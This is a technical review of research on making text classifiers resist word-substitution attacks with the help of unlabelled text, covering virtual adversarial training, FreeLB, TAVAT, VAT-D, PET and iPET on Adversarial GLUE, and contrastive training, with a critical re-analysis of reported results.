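### Results on five datasets

Miyato and colleagues used an LSTM, a network that processes a text word by word and keeps a memory of the earlier words. They tested it on film reviews (IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes), Amazon reviews of electronics (Elec), Reuters news articles (RCV1) and Wikipedia pages (DBpedia). The percentages below are the shares of ordinary test texts that the model misclassified.

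| Dataset | Labelled texts | Unlabelled texts | Baseline | Adversarial | Virtual adversarial | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 25,000 | 50,000 | 7.39% | 6.21% | 5.91% | 6.09% |
| Elec | 24,792 | 197,025 | 6.24% | 5.61% | 5.54% | 5.40% |
| RCV1 | 15,564 | 668,640 | 7.40% | 7.12% | 7.05% | 6.97% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 9,596 | 7,911,684 | 17.9% | 16.8% | 19.1% | 16.6% |
| DBpedia | 560,000 | none | 0.90% | 0.79% | 0.76% | not reported |

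On IMDB, virtual adversarial training lowered the error from 7.39% to 5.91%, which is about 370 fewer mistakes on the 25,000 test reviews. This matched the best published result at the time, which came from a more complicated model. The baseline was hard to beat because every model had first learned to predict the next word on the labelled and unlabelled texts together. The gain therefore came on top of any benefit the unlabelled texts had already provided through pre-training.

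The unlabelled reviews account for only part of the 1.48-point improvement on IMDB. Adversarial training achieved 1.18 points using the labelled reviews alone. Some of the remaining 0.30 points may come from the different loss, since virtual adversarial training also did slightly better than adversarial training on DBpedia, where there was no unlabelled pool. Running virtual adversarial training on only the labelled IMDB reviews would have isolated the contribution of the unlabelled ones, but Miyato and colleagues did not do this.

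The paper also tests whether the choice of direction matters by replacing the calculated perturbations with random noise. The error was then 7.20% with labelled reviews and 6.78% with labelled and unlabelled ones. In the second case, noise achieved about two-fifths of the improvement from calculated perturbations. Noise is weaker because an average IMDB review has 239 words with 256 numbers each, or about 61,000 numbers in all, and a random direction in a space that large is almost perpendicular to the one that changes the prediction. Typically only about 1/250 of the noise's length lies along that direction.

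The unlabelled reviews had a clearer effect on stability. Adversarial training eventually overfitted even in resisting perturbations, so its loss on perturbed test reviews began to rise. That loss stayed low with virtual adversarial training, which used the unlabelled reviews as well as the labelled ones. This is the text counterpart of the gap Zhai and colleagues found between training and test images, although the perturbations here moved embeddings rather than changing words.

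Virtual adversarial training also changed which words had similar embeddings. Pre-training places "good" and "bad" close together because they occur in similar sentences, and in the baseline model "bad" was the third-nearest word to "good". After virtual adversarial training it was the twenty-first, so a small change to the embedding of "good" is less likely to turn praise into criticism.

### Preparing the pools

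Miyato and colleagues needed to do little searching for unlabelled texts for four of the five datasets, since IMDB, Elec and RCV1 came with them and they used DBpedia without any. They still relied on other people's curation. For Elec they used a version from which earlier researchers had removed duplicate reviews, and for RCV1 they reused an existing division into training, test and unlabelled articles.

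The Rotten Tomatoes dataset has no unlabelled texts, so Miyato and colleagues used 7.9 million film reviews from Amazon. The Rotten Tomatoes texts are snippets averaging 20 words, and to train the classifier the researchers kept only Amazon texts shorter than 25 words. Each training step used 64 labelled snippets and 512 texts for the virtual adversarial loss.

This was the largest pool and the only one that did harm. Virtual adversarial training alone raised the error from 17.9% to 19.1%. Miyato and colleagues suspect that the loss on unlabelled texts overwhelmed the loss on the few, very short labelled ones, so that training favoured stable predictions over correct ones. Another possible cause is that Amazon customers write differently from the reviewers quoted on Rotten Tomatoes, but no experiment separated the two. Combining virtual adversarial training with adversarial training lowered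 the error to 16.6%, only 0.2 points (about two of the 1,066 test snippets) better than adversarial training without the pool.

Some of the routine cleaning would be a poor choice for a comment filter. Miyato and colleagues replaced punctuation with spaces and deleted every word that occurred in only one document. This removes clutter from reviews, but in a pool of moderated comments it would also delete any disguised spelling that had appeared only once, and an attacker is most likely to use those spellings.

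### From regulariser to "defence"

Miyato and colleagues presented the method as a regulariser, a way to reduce overfitting. They wrote that it was "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary" because the perturbed embeddings don't correspond to any word and an attacker can presumably change only the text.

The size of the perturbation is another reason for caution. A length of ε = 5 worked well on IMDB. Normalised embeddings with 256 dimensions have a typical length of about 16, and after training, the words nearest to "great" were at cosine distances of 0.16 or more, which is a distance of about 9 between two embeddings of typical length. By this rough calculation, the training perturbation could not move even one word as far as its nearest neighbour, whereas an attack may replace dozens of words. A short movement in the worst direction can still affect the prediction more than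 a long one in a harmless direction, so the comparison isn't conclusive, and only a test with real substitutions can settle the matter.

Goyal and colleagues nevertheless include the method in a table of defences based on virtual adversarial training. Another entry is ALUM, from *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (2020), which perturbs embeddings during pre-training as well as fine-tuning. The paper reports gains in accuracy and robustness for BERT and RoBERTa. According to *A Survey on Data Augmentation for Text Classification* (2021), the evidence for robustness came from three existing adversarial datasets. These datasets are fixed tests, not attacks aimed at the trained models.

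### Tests with real word substitutions

Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, attacked models trained with the version of Miyato and colleagues' method that uses labels. One attack, Genetic, breeds combinations of synonyms over several generations. An ordinary LSTM correctly classified 1.0% of the attacked IMDB reviews. Training on perturbed embeddings raised this to 20.1%, and raised the accuracy of a different kind of network from 7.0% to 36.7%. On a task with pairs of sentences, no gain exceeded 6.4 points.

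So the method gives some protection, but Dong and colleagues achieved 79.0% with the same LSTM by changing the shape of the region in which embeddings can move. The original method lets an embedding move equally far in every direction. A word's synonyms lie in only a few of those directions and at different distances, so a small region misses some of them and a large one includes unrelated words. Dong and colleagues instead allowed only mixtures of a word's own embedding and those of its synonyms.

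This approach requires a list of the substitutes an attacker will use. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) compared ten existing defences and one of their own without giving any of them that list. Every attack could change at most 30% of the words in a news article or 10% in a film review, with up to 50 candidates per word and a minimum similarity to the original text. Under the TextFooler attack, Dong and colleagues' method reached 39.0% on AG News articles when it shared the attacker's synonyms and 28.2% when it did not.

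The comparison also included several methods that perturb embeddings in every direction and so need no synonym list. The figures below are for BERT when attacked with TextFooler.

| Training method | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 19.1% | 10.3% |
| Altered texts added to the training data | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| FreeLB (several small steps) | 31.6% | 29.4% |
| TAVAT (limits set word by word) | 31.0% | 28.2% |
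| FreeLB++ (more steps, no limit on length) | 51.5% | 45.3% |

FreeLB++ is Li and colleagues' variant of FreeLB that drops the cap on the length of the perturbation. Earlier researchers had set this cap very low because they were mainly interested in ordinary accuracy. In a separate experiment on AG News, raising FreeLB's cap from 0.01 to 1 increased adversarial accuracy from 30.5% to 45.8%, while ordinary accuracy fell by only half a point. However, TAVAT did better than FreeLB++ on AG News under BERT-Attack, which uses a language model to propose substitutes, with 45.0% against 41.8%.

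Perturbing embeddings can therefore protect a pre-trained classifier against word substitution, provided the perturbations are large enough. The similarity limit was TextFooler's usual one, which Morris and colleagues had found too loose to preserve meaning, so some of the remaining errors may be correct labels for texts whose meaning had changed. But the classifiers in both comparisons were trained only on labelled texts, so the results do not show whether adding unlabelled texts would help further.

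### Perturbations that depend on the word

*TAVAT* (Li and Qiu, 2021) modifies the perturbation in two ways. Earlier methods start from fresh random noise for every batch of texts, although a word such as "imbecile" is probably vulnerable to similar perturbations wherever it occurs. TAVAT therefore stores a perturbation for each word in the vocabulary and starts from it when the word next appears. It also limits each word's perturbation separately, so that words with a strong influence on the loss can move further than words such as "the".

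The name is short for token-aware virtual adversarial training. Li and Qiu use "virtual" because the perturbed examples are not real texts, whereas Miyato and colleagues used it because the model's own prediction replaces the missing label. Li and Qiu's loss includes the correct label, and they used no unlabelled pool.

In the TAVAT paper's own test on IMDB against TextFooler, a word-level attack, accuracy under attack rose only from 13.6% to 15.8%. Even this gain is doubtful, because the paper gives the model's ordinary accuracy as 98.9% in this test but 95.7% elsewhere. However, the attack had to change 17.3% of the words on average, up from 6.1%. That probably explains much of the difference from the 18-point gain in Li and colleagues' comparison, where an attack could change at most 10% of the words in a film review. TAVAT's protection therefore depends on how much an attacker can rewrite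 before a reader notices.

### Replacing words during training

Park, Kim and Kang (2021), in *Consistency Training with Virtual Adversarial Discrete Perturbation*, moved the perturbation from embeddings back to words, still without using labels. Their method, VAT-D, picks a quarter of the words in a text at random. For each, it uses a language model to find the ten words that best fit the position, then substitutes the one with the largest estimated effect on the prediction. Training penalises the difference between the predictions on the original and altered texts.

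To estimate the effect of each candidate, the program multiplies the gradient by the difference between the new embedding and the old one. The zero gradient is a problem again here. Park and colleagues solved it without noise, by exaggerating the model's confidence on the original text. They squared the probabilities and rescaled them to add up to one, which turns 80% and 20% into 94% and 6%. The exaggerated prediction already differs from the real one, so the gradient is no longer zero.

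The experiments trained classifiers to sort news articles, questions and Wikipedia entries by topic, using unlabelled pools of 20,000 to 70,000 texts. With ten labelled articles per category on AG News, ordinary fine-tuning of BERT was 79.4% accurate, virtual adversarial training on embeddings 82.3% and VAT-D 86.2%. Choosing at random among the ten candidates that VAT-D searches gave 83.8%, so the search added 2.4 points. With 2,500 labelled articles per category, VAT-D's lead over ordinary fine-tuning shrank from 6.8 points to 0.7.

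These figures all measure ordinary accuracy. To test robustness, Park and colleagues used Adversarial NLI, a set of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool language models. VAT-D raised accuracy on it from 49.7% to 57.4%, but this experiment used only labelled data, and the training data included examples from Adversarial NLI. They did not run a word-substitution attack or test the robustness of any model trained with unlabelled data.

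Using real words also brings back the risk of changing a text's meaning. In Park and colleagues' examples, a bomb outside the "Indonesian embassy" becomes one outside the "Jakarta embassy", and a musician's birthday moves from 4 to 8 August. They point out that neither change affects the topic, but they would want further checks for tasks that depend on such facts. A toxicity filter would also need such checks, to rule out pairs like "incompetent idiots" and "capable geeks".

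### How much unlabelled text, and which

Kitada and Iyatomi (2021), in *Making Attention Mechanisms More Robust and Interpretable with Virtual Adversarial Training*, perturbed a different part of the model, the attention scores, which determine how much each word contributes to the prediction. Their study is useful here mainly because they varied the unlabelled pool. They drew their unlabelled texts from the One Billion Word Benchmark, a corpus for training language models with no particular connection to the classification tasks.

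With 50,000 of these texts, the F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) on short film reviews was 83.18%, compared with 79.27% for ordinary training. On IMDB, 150,000 texts helped raise the score from 88.77% to 92.48%. Perturbing word embeddings, using the same pools of texts, gave almost the same scores, 83.04% and 92.21%. On both datasets, performance improved until the pool was about seven times as large as the labelled set.

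Kitada and Iyatomi then compared a random selection of unlabelled texts with one that favoured texts similar to the labelled examples. They measured similarity by shared words or by average embeddings. The F1 scores differed by at most 0.04 points. They conclude that the method needs no careful selection of unlabelled data, which seems to contradict the image experiments, where a random pool gave almost no gain.

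Kitada and Iyatomi use "robustness" to mean better prediction on ordinary texts and did not run any word-level attack, whereas Carmon and colleagues measured accuracy under attack. Kitada and Iyatomi also drew both of their selections from the same general corpus, so the nearest texts to a film review may still have been quite unlike one. A pool of actual film reviews would have been a stronger test of whether relevance matters. Choosing similar texts did make the model's attention agree more closely with a separate measure of each word's importance. The result is reasonable evidence that a general pool can improve ordinary accuracy, at least in the recurrent networks they used, but it does not justify skipping selection when the aim is to resist attacks.

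### Adversarial learning for accuracy

*READ* (2025), by Sharma, Kumar and Kumar, also uses an adversarial method to reduce the need for labels, but here "adversarial" means that two models are trained against each other. A generator learns from unlabelled texts to write new ones, producing "How can I find an epicenter?", for example, from questions like "How do they find an epicenter?". The classifier learns the task's usual categories plus an extra one for generated text, and the generator receives a higher reward when the classifier classifies its output as real.

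Sharma and colleagues tested this on questions sorted by type of answer and on film reviews with five grades of sentiment. They report a 68% gain in accuracy over ordinary fine-tuning of BERT with 108 labelled questions in six categories, and a 14% gain with 85 labelled reviews. The advantage narrowed on both tasks as they added labels. They did not attack the classifiers, so the gains show that unlabelled text can make up for scarce labels on ordinary inputs, but not whether it helps on altered ones.

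## A few-shot classifier tested on Adversarial GLUE

The experiments on embeddings left open whether adding an unlabelled pool helps a pre-trained classifier resist attacks. In 2023, Nookala and colleagues tested one way of adding such a pool. They trained the same language model in five ways, one of which used unlabelled texts, and measured accuracy on *Adversarial GLUE*. Four of the five were few-shot methods, which learn from a few labelled examples, here 64 per category. They concluded that unlabelled data made few-shot classifiers more robust than a classifier trained on the full labelled datasets.

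The study used language models from 2018 and 2019 and prompting methods from 2020, and its largest model had 355 million parameters. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2021) had already found in *FewNLU* that the gains from some few-shot methods shrink when the pre-trained model is larger. The accuracies below are therefore a poor guide to current classifiers. Whether they support the claim about unlabelled data depends instead on how the methods differed.

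### Classification by filling in a blank

Ordinary fine-tuning adds a new layer with random weights to the language model. For a task with two categories, that layer has 2,048 weights in RoBERTa-large, and 32 labelled examples are very few for setting them. Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020), in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, avoided the new layer by turning classification into the exercise the model already knows, predicting a hidden word. The program adds a template to the film review "No reason to watch it.", which gives

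No reason to watch it. It was ____.

It then takes the model's scores for two words in the blank, "terrible" for negative and "great" for positive, and converts them into probabilities with the softmax, as an ordinary classifier does with its category scores. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's existing weights to make the correct word more probable. For a pair of sentences, the blank goes between them and the candidate words are "Yes", "Maybe" and "No".

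With 16 labelled reviews per category, this method was 92.7% accurate, compared with 81.4% for ordinary fine-tuning. On sentence pairs, the figures were 77.2% and 48.4%. But small changes to the prompt could reduce accuracy considerably. Reversing the order of the two sentences lowered it from 77.2% to 62.9%, and swapping "great" and "terrible" lowered it from 92.7% to 83.2%.

### LM-BFF, PET and iPET

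LM-BFF, the full method from Gao and colleagues, also adds solved examples after the review and its blank. Each example is a similar labelled review with the blank filled in, such as "A warm, funny film. It was great.", and there is one from each category. At test time, the method averages the predictions over different sets of these examples. LM-BFF uses no unlabelled text.

The original form of pattern-exploiting training (PET) uses unlabelled data. In *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*, Schick and Schütze (2020) fine-tuned a separate model for each of several templates, because nobody can tell which template is best without a large labelled test set. They combined the models' scores to assign label probabilities to a pool of unlabelled texts, then trained an ordinary classifier on those probabilities.

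Models trained this way cannot learn from one another, and a poor template can add many wrong pseudo-labels. The iterative version, iPET, addresses this with several generations of models:

1. Fine-tune a model for each template on the labelled examples.
2. For each model, have a random quarter of the other models assign pseudo-labels to the pool.
3. Add some of these texts to that model's training set, favouring confident predictions and keeping the categories in their original proportions. The set becomes five times as large.
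4. Train a new generation on the enlarged sets, and repeat until each model has learned from at least 1,000 examples.
5. Use the last generation to label the pool for the final classifier.

With only ten labelled examples for sorting questions into ten topics, ordinary fine-tuning did no better than guessing, while PET was 63.8% accurate and iPET 70.7%. The advantage faded with more labels, and with 1,000 labelled news articles, PET and ordinary fine-tuning both reached 86.9%. Growing the training set gradually also mattered. When Schick and Schütze skipped two generations and had an early one label a large set at once, accuracy fell, probably because too many of the pseudo-labels were wrong. They measured only ordinary accuracy, not accuracy under attack.

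### How the 2023 study ran these methods

Nookala and colleagues used ALBERT-xxlarge, a language model with 235 million parameters, for their main comparison. Besides LM-BFF, PET and iPET, they included ordinary fine-tuning on 64 labelled texts per category, which they call classic fine-tuning, and full fine-tuning on all the labelled data.

The version of PET in this study trains a model for each of four templates and averages their predictions at test time. It omits the original method's last step, which trains a classifier on a pool of unlabelled text. In the original experiments with ten labels, that step had added only 0.5 to 1.2 points to the accuracy of the averaged models. PET in this study therefore tests how much several templates can achieve without unlabelled text.

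The iPET experiment was much smaller than the original. Nookala and colleagues drew two random sets, or folds, of 64 labelled texts per category and trained a model on each. The model from one fold then assigned pseudo-labels to texts from an unlabelled pool of 500, which were used to train the model in the other fold. There were three generations, each with a training set three times as large as the last.

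These numbers are not quite consistent. In a task with two categories, each fold has 128 labelled texts, so the second generation needs 384 texts and the third 1,152. Besides the 128 labelled texts, the third generation would need 1,024 pseudo-labelled ones, but the pool has only 500. Either the program used some texts more than once or the last training set was smaller than planned.

### The tasks and the adversarial texts

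GLUE is a collection of English classification tasks that researchers used widely to compare language models. *Adversarial GLUE* covers five of them. Wang and colleagues, who built it, published a small development set but kept most of the texts hidden so that developers couldn't tune their models to the test.

| Task | What the classifier decides | GLUE training texts | Hidden test texts | Public development texts |
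|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Whether a sentence from a film review is positive | 67,349 | 1,420 | 148 |
| QQP | Whether two questions mean the same | 363,846 | 422 | 78 |
| MNLI | Whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither | 392,702 | 1,864 | 121 + 162 |
| RTE | Whether one passage implies another | 2,490 | 304 | 81 |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence contains the answer to a question | 104,743 | 968 | 148 |
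| Total | | | 4,978 | 738 |

MNLI has two test sets, one of "matched" texts from the same genres as the training data and one of "mismatched" texts from other genres. Nookala and colleagues count them as separate tasks, for a total of six.

Wang and colleagues made the word-level attacks by running five attack programs on texts from the GLUE development sets. They kept an altered text only if it fooled every one of their BERT and RoBERTa models and the program had changed no more than 15% of the words. Of the altered film reviews, 62% did not fool every model and another 16% had too many changed words. Annotators then rejected about half of the remainder. Each annotator had to label at least 17 of 20 practice examples correctly before joining this work.

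About a third of the test set didn't go through that check. It consists of texts with irrelevant additions, which Wang and colleagues considered valid by construction, and 747 examples from earlier collections that people had written or built from templates. Those 747 are not altered GLUE texts, so the fall from ordinary to adversarial accuracy is partly due to different and harder material. A fully fine-tuned ALBERT correctly classified 73% of texts from one word-substitution program, but only 27% of sentence pairs that people had written to fool language models.

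### Results

The table gives ordinary accuracy followed by accuracy on adversarial texts, in per cent. The few-shot figures are averages over five runs.

| Task | Full fine-tuning | Classic few-shot | LM-BFF | PET | iPET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 95.2 → 66.8 | 85.6 → 56.2 | 94.0 → 54.1 | 93.4 → 61.7 | 93.4 → 65.9 |
| QQP | 92.3 → 56.4 | 75.0 → 57.2 | 80.1 → 46.2 | 73.7 → 59.3 | 79.4 → 59.6 |
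| MNLI matched | 89.3 → 51.8 | 52.3 → 37.7 | 76.7 → 47.1 | 74.6 → 55.6 | 76.1 → 60.3 |
| MNLI mismatched | 89.9 → 44.2 | 53.5 → 41.6 | 78.3 → 40.1 | 75.7 → 44.8 | 77.3 → 47.2 |
| RTE | 88.4 → 73.0 | 56.9 → 53.3 | 78.1 → 58.8 | 72.5 → 54.0 | 74.2 → 58.1 |
| QNLI | 95.3 → 63.8 | 76.8 → 59.6 | 81.4 → 61.5 | 81.6 → 67.9 | 84.6 → 57.4 |
| Average | 91.7 → 59.3 | 66.2 → 50.9 | 81.4 → 51.3 | 78.6 → 57.2 | 80.8 → 58.1 |

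Nookala and colleagues base their conclusion on the relative drop, the fall in accuracy divided by ordinary accuracy.

| Task | Full fine-tuning | Classic few-shot | LM-BFF | PET | iPET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 30.4% | 34.3% | 42.4% | 33.9% | 29.4% |
| QQP | 38.7% | 23.7% | 42.3% | 19.5% | 24.9% |
| MNLI matched | 42.3% | 27.9% | 38.6% | 24.6% | 20.8% |
| MNLI mismatched | 50.8% | 22.2% | 48.8% | 40.8% | 38.9% |
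| RTE | 15.7% | 6.3% | 24.7% | 25.5% | 21.7% |
| QNLI | 32.2% | 22.4% | 24.4% | 16.8% | 32.1% |
| Average | 35.3% | 23.1% | 36.9% | 27.2% | 28.1% |

LM-BFF had a larger average drop than full fine-tuning, which the paper interprets as a weakness of few-shot prompting. iPET had a smaller drop than full fine-tuning, both on average and on five of the six tasks. The paper concludes that unlabelled data "flips the trend".

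### Did unlabelled data reverse a trend?

There was hardly any trend to reverse, because the average drops for LM-BFF and full fine-tuning differ by 1.6 points and each method had the larger drop on three tasks. The paper reports that LM-BFF had the larger drop on four tasks, but its own figures show three.

Nookala and colleagues also contrast their LM-BFF result with two studies from 2022, one by Nelson Liu and colleagues and one by Anas Awadalla and colleagues. Both found few-shot prompting more robust than full fine-tuning on naturally shifted text. A difference of 1.6 points is weak evidence that shifted and adversarial text give different results, though it is reasonable to expect that they would.

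The advantage of iPET over full fine-tuning looks more substantial, at 7.2 points on average, but on two of the five tasks it is only 1.0 point (SST-2) and 0.1 (QNLI). (Several published drops for full fine-tuning don't match the published accuracies. Recalculating them changes these two advantages to 0.4 and 0.9.) More importantly, full fine-tuning was slightly more accurate under attack, averaging 59.3% against iPET's 58.1%. Its relative drop was larger only because its ordinary accuracy was higher, 91.7% against 80.8%. If iPET had matched that ordinary accuracy and done no better under attack, it would have had the larger drop, at 36.6%.

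Classic few-shot fine-tuning had the smallest average drop of all five methods, but also the lowest accuracy on both clean and adversarial text. Its accuracy on RTE was 56.9% before any attack, close enough to the 50% expected from guessing that it had little room to fall.

The same effect appears within a single method when the number of labels changes. When Nookala and colleagues gave LM-BFF 256 labelled examples per category instead of 16, its accuracy on matched MNLI rose from 69.1% to 83.2% on ordinary texts and from 49.1% to 53.6% on adversarial ones, but the relative drop in accuracy from ordinary to adversarial texts grew from 28.9% to 35.6%.

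The paper uses the relative drop because it measures how far ordinary accuracy would mislead a developer who had never tested the classifier under attack. That is useful to know, but it doesn't measure which classifier resists attacks best.

### Two sets of test texts

Even the comparison of 59.3% with 58.1% is doubtful, because the two figures probably come from different texts. The row for full fine-tuning contains 14 scores besides its two averages, including F1 scores for QQP. After rounding, all 14 match the results that Wang and colleagues published for ALBERT in 2021. The row is also the only one without standard deviations. Nookala and colleagues appear to have reused the 2021 results, which came from the 4,978 hidden test texts.

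The few-shot classifiers were probably tested on the 738 public texts instead. According to the AdvGLUE website, the hidden set became public only on 25 January 2024. Until then, researchers had to submit each model for scoring, and this study's main comparison alone involved about a hundred few-shot models. In the published version's checklist, Nookala and colleagues also describe their data splits as publicly available for download. But a caption in the paper refers to the "test set", so the evidence isn't conclusive.

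The QQP results offer a further check. The F1 score depends on how many equivalent pairs the classifier finds and on its total number of errors:

F1 = 2 × found / (2 × found + errors)

iPET's accuracy was 59.6% and its F1 score was 59.4%. On the 422 hidden pairs, that accuracy means about 170 errors, and iPET would have had to find practically all of the 125 equivalent pairs to reach that F1 score. On ordinary text, it found only about 82% of equivalent pairs. On the 78 public pairs, the same scores would mean that it found 23 of the 32 equivalent pairs, which is far more plausible. The calculation is approximate because the scores are averages over five runs, but it clearly indicates that they come from the public set.

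The hidden and public sets are not interchangeable, since a classifier that always predicted "not equivalent" would be right on 70% of the hidden QQP pairs and 59% of the public ones. The public sets are also small. An accuracy near 58% on the 81 RTE texts has a standard error of about 5.5 points, and the average over all six tasks has a standard error of about 2 points. A 1.2-point gap between full fine-tuning and iPET is therefore too small to show which is more robust.

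This uncertainty could also work in iPET's favour. If the figures are roughly comparable, a classifier that learned from a few hundred labels was about as accurate under attack as one that, for most tasks, learned from tens or hundreds of thousands. The test may partly explain this, because few-shot classifiers may not share the weaknesses of the fully fine-tuned models that the word-level attacks had to fool.

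Wang and colleagues considered a similar objection and replied that the attacks transfer to other models. ELECTRA, which wasn't used to make the attacks, scored 41.7%, lower than RoBERTa's 50.2%. However, ELECTRA was also fully fine-tuned on GLUE, so its score doesn't show how well the attacks transfer to few-shot classifiers.

### The gain over LM-BFF

The comparison between iPET and LM-BFF is better evidence for unlabelled data. They had nearly the same ordinary accuracy, 80.8% and 81.4%, and there is no sign that their test texts differed. iPET was 6.8 percentage points more accurate under attack. That is more than twice the standard error of the difference, by a rough calculation from the size of the public sets.

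The gain is also large for this benchmark. In tests by Wang and colleagues, SMART, a fine-tuning method that includes a form of virtual adversarial training, raised RoBERTa's average from 50.2% to 53.7% but lowered BERT's from 33.7% to 30.3%. FreeLB, which perturbs embeddings in several small steps, raised RoBERTa's average by only 0.3 points. Those models were trained on the full labelled datasets, so the comparison gives only a rough sense of scale.

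The average over six tasks hides two on which iPET, the method with unlabelled text, did worse than LM-BFF. iPET was between 7 and 13 points more accurate on four tasks, but 0.7 points less accurate on RTE and 4.1 points less accurate on QNLI.

The two folds could also explain the result. Unless they overlapped, iPET drew on 128 labelled texts per category, while LM-BFF drew on 64. Each final iPET model was trained directly on only its own 64, but its pseudo-labels came from a model trained on the other 64. The experiment that varied the number of labels partly tests this explanation on two tasks.

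| Adversarial accuracy | SST-2 | MNLI matched |
|---|---|---|
| LM-BFF, 16 labels per category | 56.5% | 49.1% |
| LM-BFF, 64 labels per category | 54.1% | 47.1% |
| LM-BFF, 128 labels per category | 58.8% | 51.7% |
| LM-BFF, 256 labels per category | 63.1% | 53.6% |
| iPET, two folds of 64 | 65.9% | 60.3% |

Doubling LM-BFF's labels from 64 to 128 raised its score by less than 5 points on each task, while iPET led by 11.8 points on SST-2 and 13.2 on matched MNLI. LM-BFF still trailed iPET with 256 labels per category. Extra labels are unlikely to explain all of iPET's lead on these tasks, though they may explain more than a third of it.

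In the same table, LM-BFF scored lowest on both tasks with 64 labels, the number used in the main comparison. This may be chance, because results varied considerably between sets of runs. In a separate comparison of language models, the same ALBERT model trained with LM-BFF and 64 labels scored 51.6% on matched MNLI, not 47.1%. Using that score would reduce iPET's lead on the task from 13.2 points to 8.7.

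### Other differences between the methods

PET's result is the main reason to doubt that the unlabelled texts caused the gain. PET used none of them, yet under attack it was 5.9 points more accurate than LM-BFF, which is nearly nine-tenths of iPET's gain. The remaining difference of 0.9 points between PET and iPET is well within the margin of error. The two differed much more on individual tasks, in both directions. For example, iPET was 4.7 points better than PET on matched MNLI and 10.5 points worse on QNLI.

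Nookala and colleagues suggest that PET gains from averaging over four templates, which makes it less sensitive to changes in the input, and that iPET gains from the unlabelled texts, which expose it to more varied examples. Both explanations are reasonable, but the two gains could also share a cause. Unlike LM-BFF, neither PET nor iPET adds demonstrations to the input, and both trained for 250 steps rather than 1,000. If demonstrations or longer training make a classifier easier to fool, PET and iPET would both do better than LM-BFF even if neither the templates nor the unlabelled texts helped.

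The study doesn't test a classifier that uses a single template without demonstrations or a pool, so it can't separate these possibilities. Zheng and colleagues had found a similar problem with ordinary accuracy. When they tested several few-shot methods under one procedure, the differences between methods didn't match earlier papers' estimates, and no method was best on most tasks.

Nookala and colleagues cite the image experiments by Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues as support, but those experiments trained models on altered images, whereas iPET trains on unaltered text and has no penalty for unstable predictions. In Carmon and colleagues' image experiments, self-training without such a penalty gave an adversarial accuracy of 0%, though under an attack aimed at the model. *Adversarial GLUE* is a milder test because its attacks were fixed in advance, and a classifier that has simply learned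 the task better may resist many of them. Nookala and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that later work use attacks aimed at the trained models, with people checking the results.

### An experiment that would isolate the pool

A clearer test would vary only the training texts. Every classifier would use the same template and the same number of training steps, and none would use demonstrations.

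| Classifier | Labelled texts per category | Additional texts |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 64 | none |
| More labels | 128 | none |
| Pool | 64 | 500 from the task, with pseudo-labels |
| Labelled pool | 64 | the same 500, with correct labels |
| Unrelated pool | 64 | 500 from elsewhere, with pseudo-labels |

The difference in results between the pool version and the baseline would be the effect of the unlabelled texts. The model that assigns the pool's pseudo-labels would have to learn from the same 64 examples per category, because training it on a second fold would bring in extra labels. Comparing the pool with its correctly labelled copy would show how much harm the wrong pseudo-labels do, as Carmon and colleagues did with images of digits. The unrelated pool would show whether the texts have to resemble the task. Training each version again with four templates would show whether a pool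 adds anything to what PET already achieves.

All of these classifiers, and a fully fine-tuned one, would need to be tested on the same adversarial texts. This has been easier since 2024, because anyone can download the 4,978 test texts. Using this larger set would also roughly halve the standard error. A second test should attack each classifier directly.

### The cost of each remedy

Nookala and colleagues list a drawback of each method that improved robustness in their experiments. Using several templates requires training several models and running all of them on every text. Adding labelled examples defeats the purpose of few-shot learning, and larger models are harder to deploy. They also note that unlabelled data requires curation, "albeit no annotation".

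Some other remedies had larger effects than the unlabelled pool. With LM-BFF, replacing the smallest ALBERT model with the largest raised adversarial accuracy on SST-2 from 34.2% to 54.1%. Replacing BERT with RoBERTa, a model of similar size, raised it from 29.9% to 58.8%. Running RoBERTa instead of BERT takes almost no extra compute, so a developer with an old classifier might do better to change the language model before collecting a pool.

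The final step of the original PET trains a single classifier on the templates' combined predictions for unlabelled text, so only one model has to run after training. Unlabelled text used this way saves computing time even if it adds nothing to robustness.

The phrase "no annotation" is accurate for the pool in this experiment, but curation is harder than benchmarks make it look. Schick and Schütze built their pools by taking 10,000 texts per category from labelled datasets and removing the labels. The texts were relevant to the task and balanced across categories because someone had already annotated them.

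A developer building a comment filter would have no such starting point. Suppose again that one raw comment in a hundred is toxic, and the developer starts with 64 labelled comments of each kind. To triple the training set each generation while keeping it balanced, iPET needs 128 new toxic comments for its second generation and 512 for its third. A raw pool of 500 comments, the size used in this study, contains about five. Even if the filter recognised every toxic comment, the pool would need about 12,800 comments for the second generation and 51,200 for the third. With a smaller pool, either the training set would become unbalanced or its toxic half would include harmless comments.

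## Contrastive training against word substitution

iPET's training had no penalty for unstable predictions. Meng, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks*, instead ran an attack program on unlabelled texts and trained BERT to treat the original and altered versions alike, before it saw any labels. They then attacked the finished classifiers directly, which neither Nookala and colleagues nor Park and colleagues did with models trained on a pool.

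### Learning from pairs of texts

Contrastive learning trains a model's representations, the lists of numbers it converts whole texts into. The program makes an altered version of each text and trains the model to represent the two versions similarly and other texts differently. For the comment filter, "Sword is a total knucklehead" could be paired with "Sword is a total imbecile", and "Thanks for fixing the date" would be one of the other texts.

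The loss for a text with representation z is

loss = −log [ exp(z · z′ / τ) / Σ exp(z · zₖ / τ) ]

Here z′ represents the altered version, and the sum runs over z′ and the other texts. The product z · z′ measures similarity, and the constant τ sets how strongly similarity affects the loss. If τ is 1, the altered version has a similarity of 2 to the original, and two other texts have similarities of 1 and 0, the loss is 0.41. If the altered version's similarity were 1 instead, the loss would be 0.86.

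Including other texts in the comparison prevents the model from giving every text the same representation. A model that did so would match all its pairs perfectly, but its contrastive loss would be high because it couldn't tell the altered version from the other texts. The drawback is that, without labels, the program also pushes apart texts in the same category. AG's News has four topics, so perhaps a quarter of the other articles share the original's topic.

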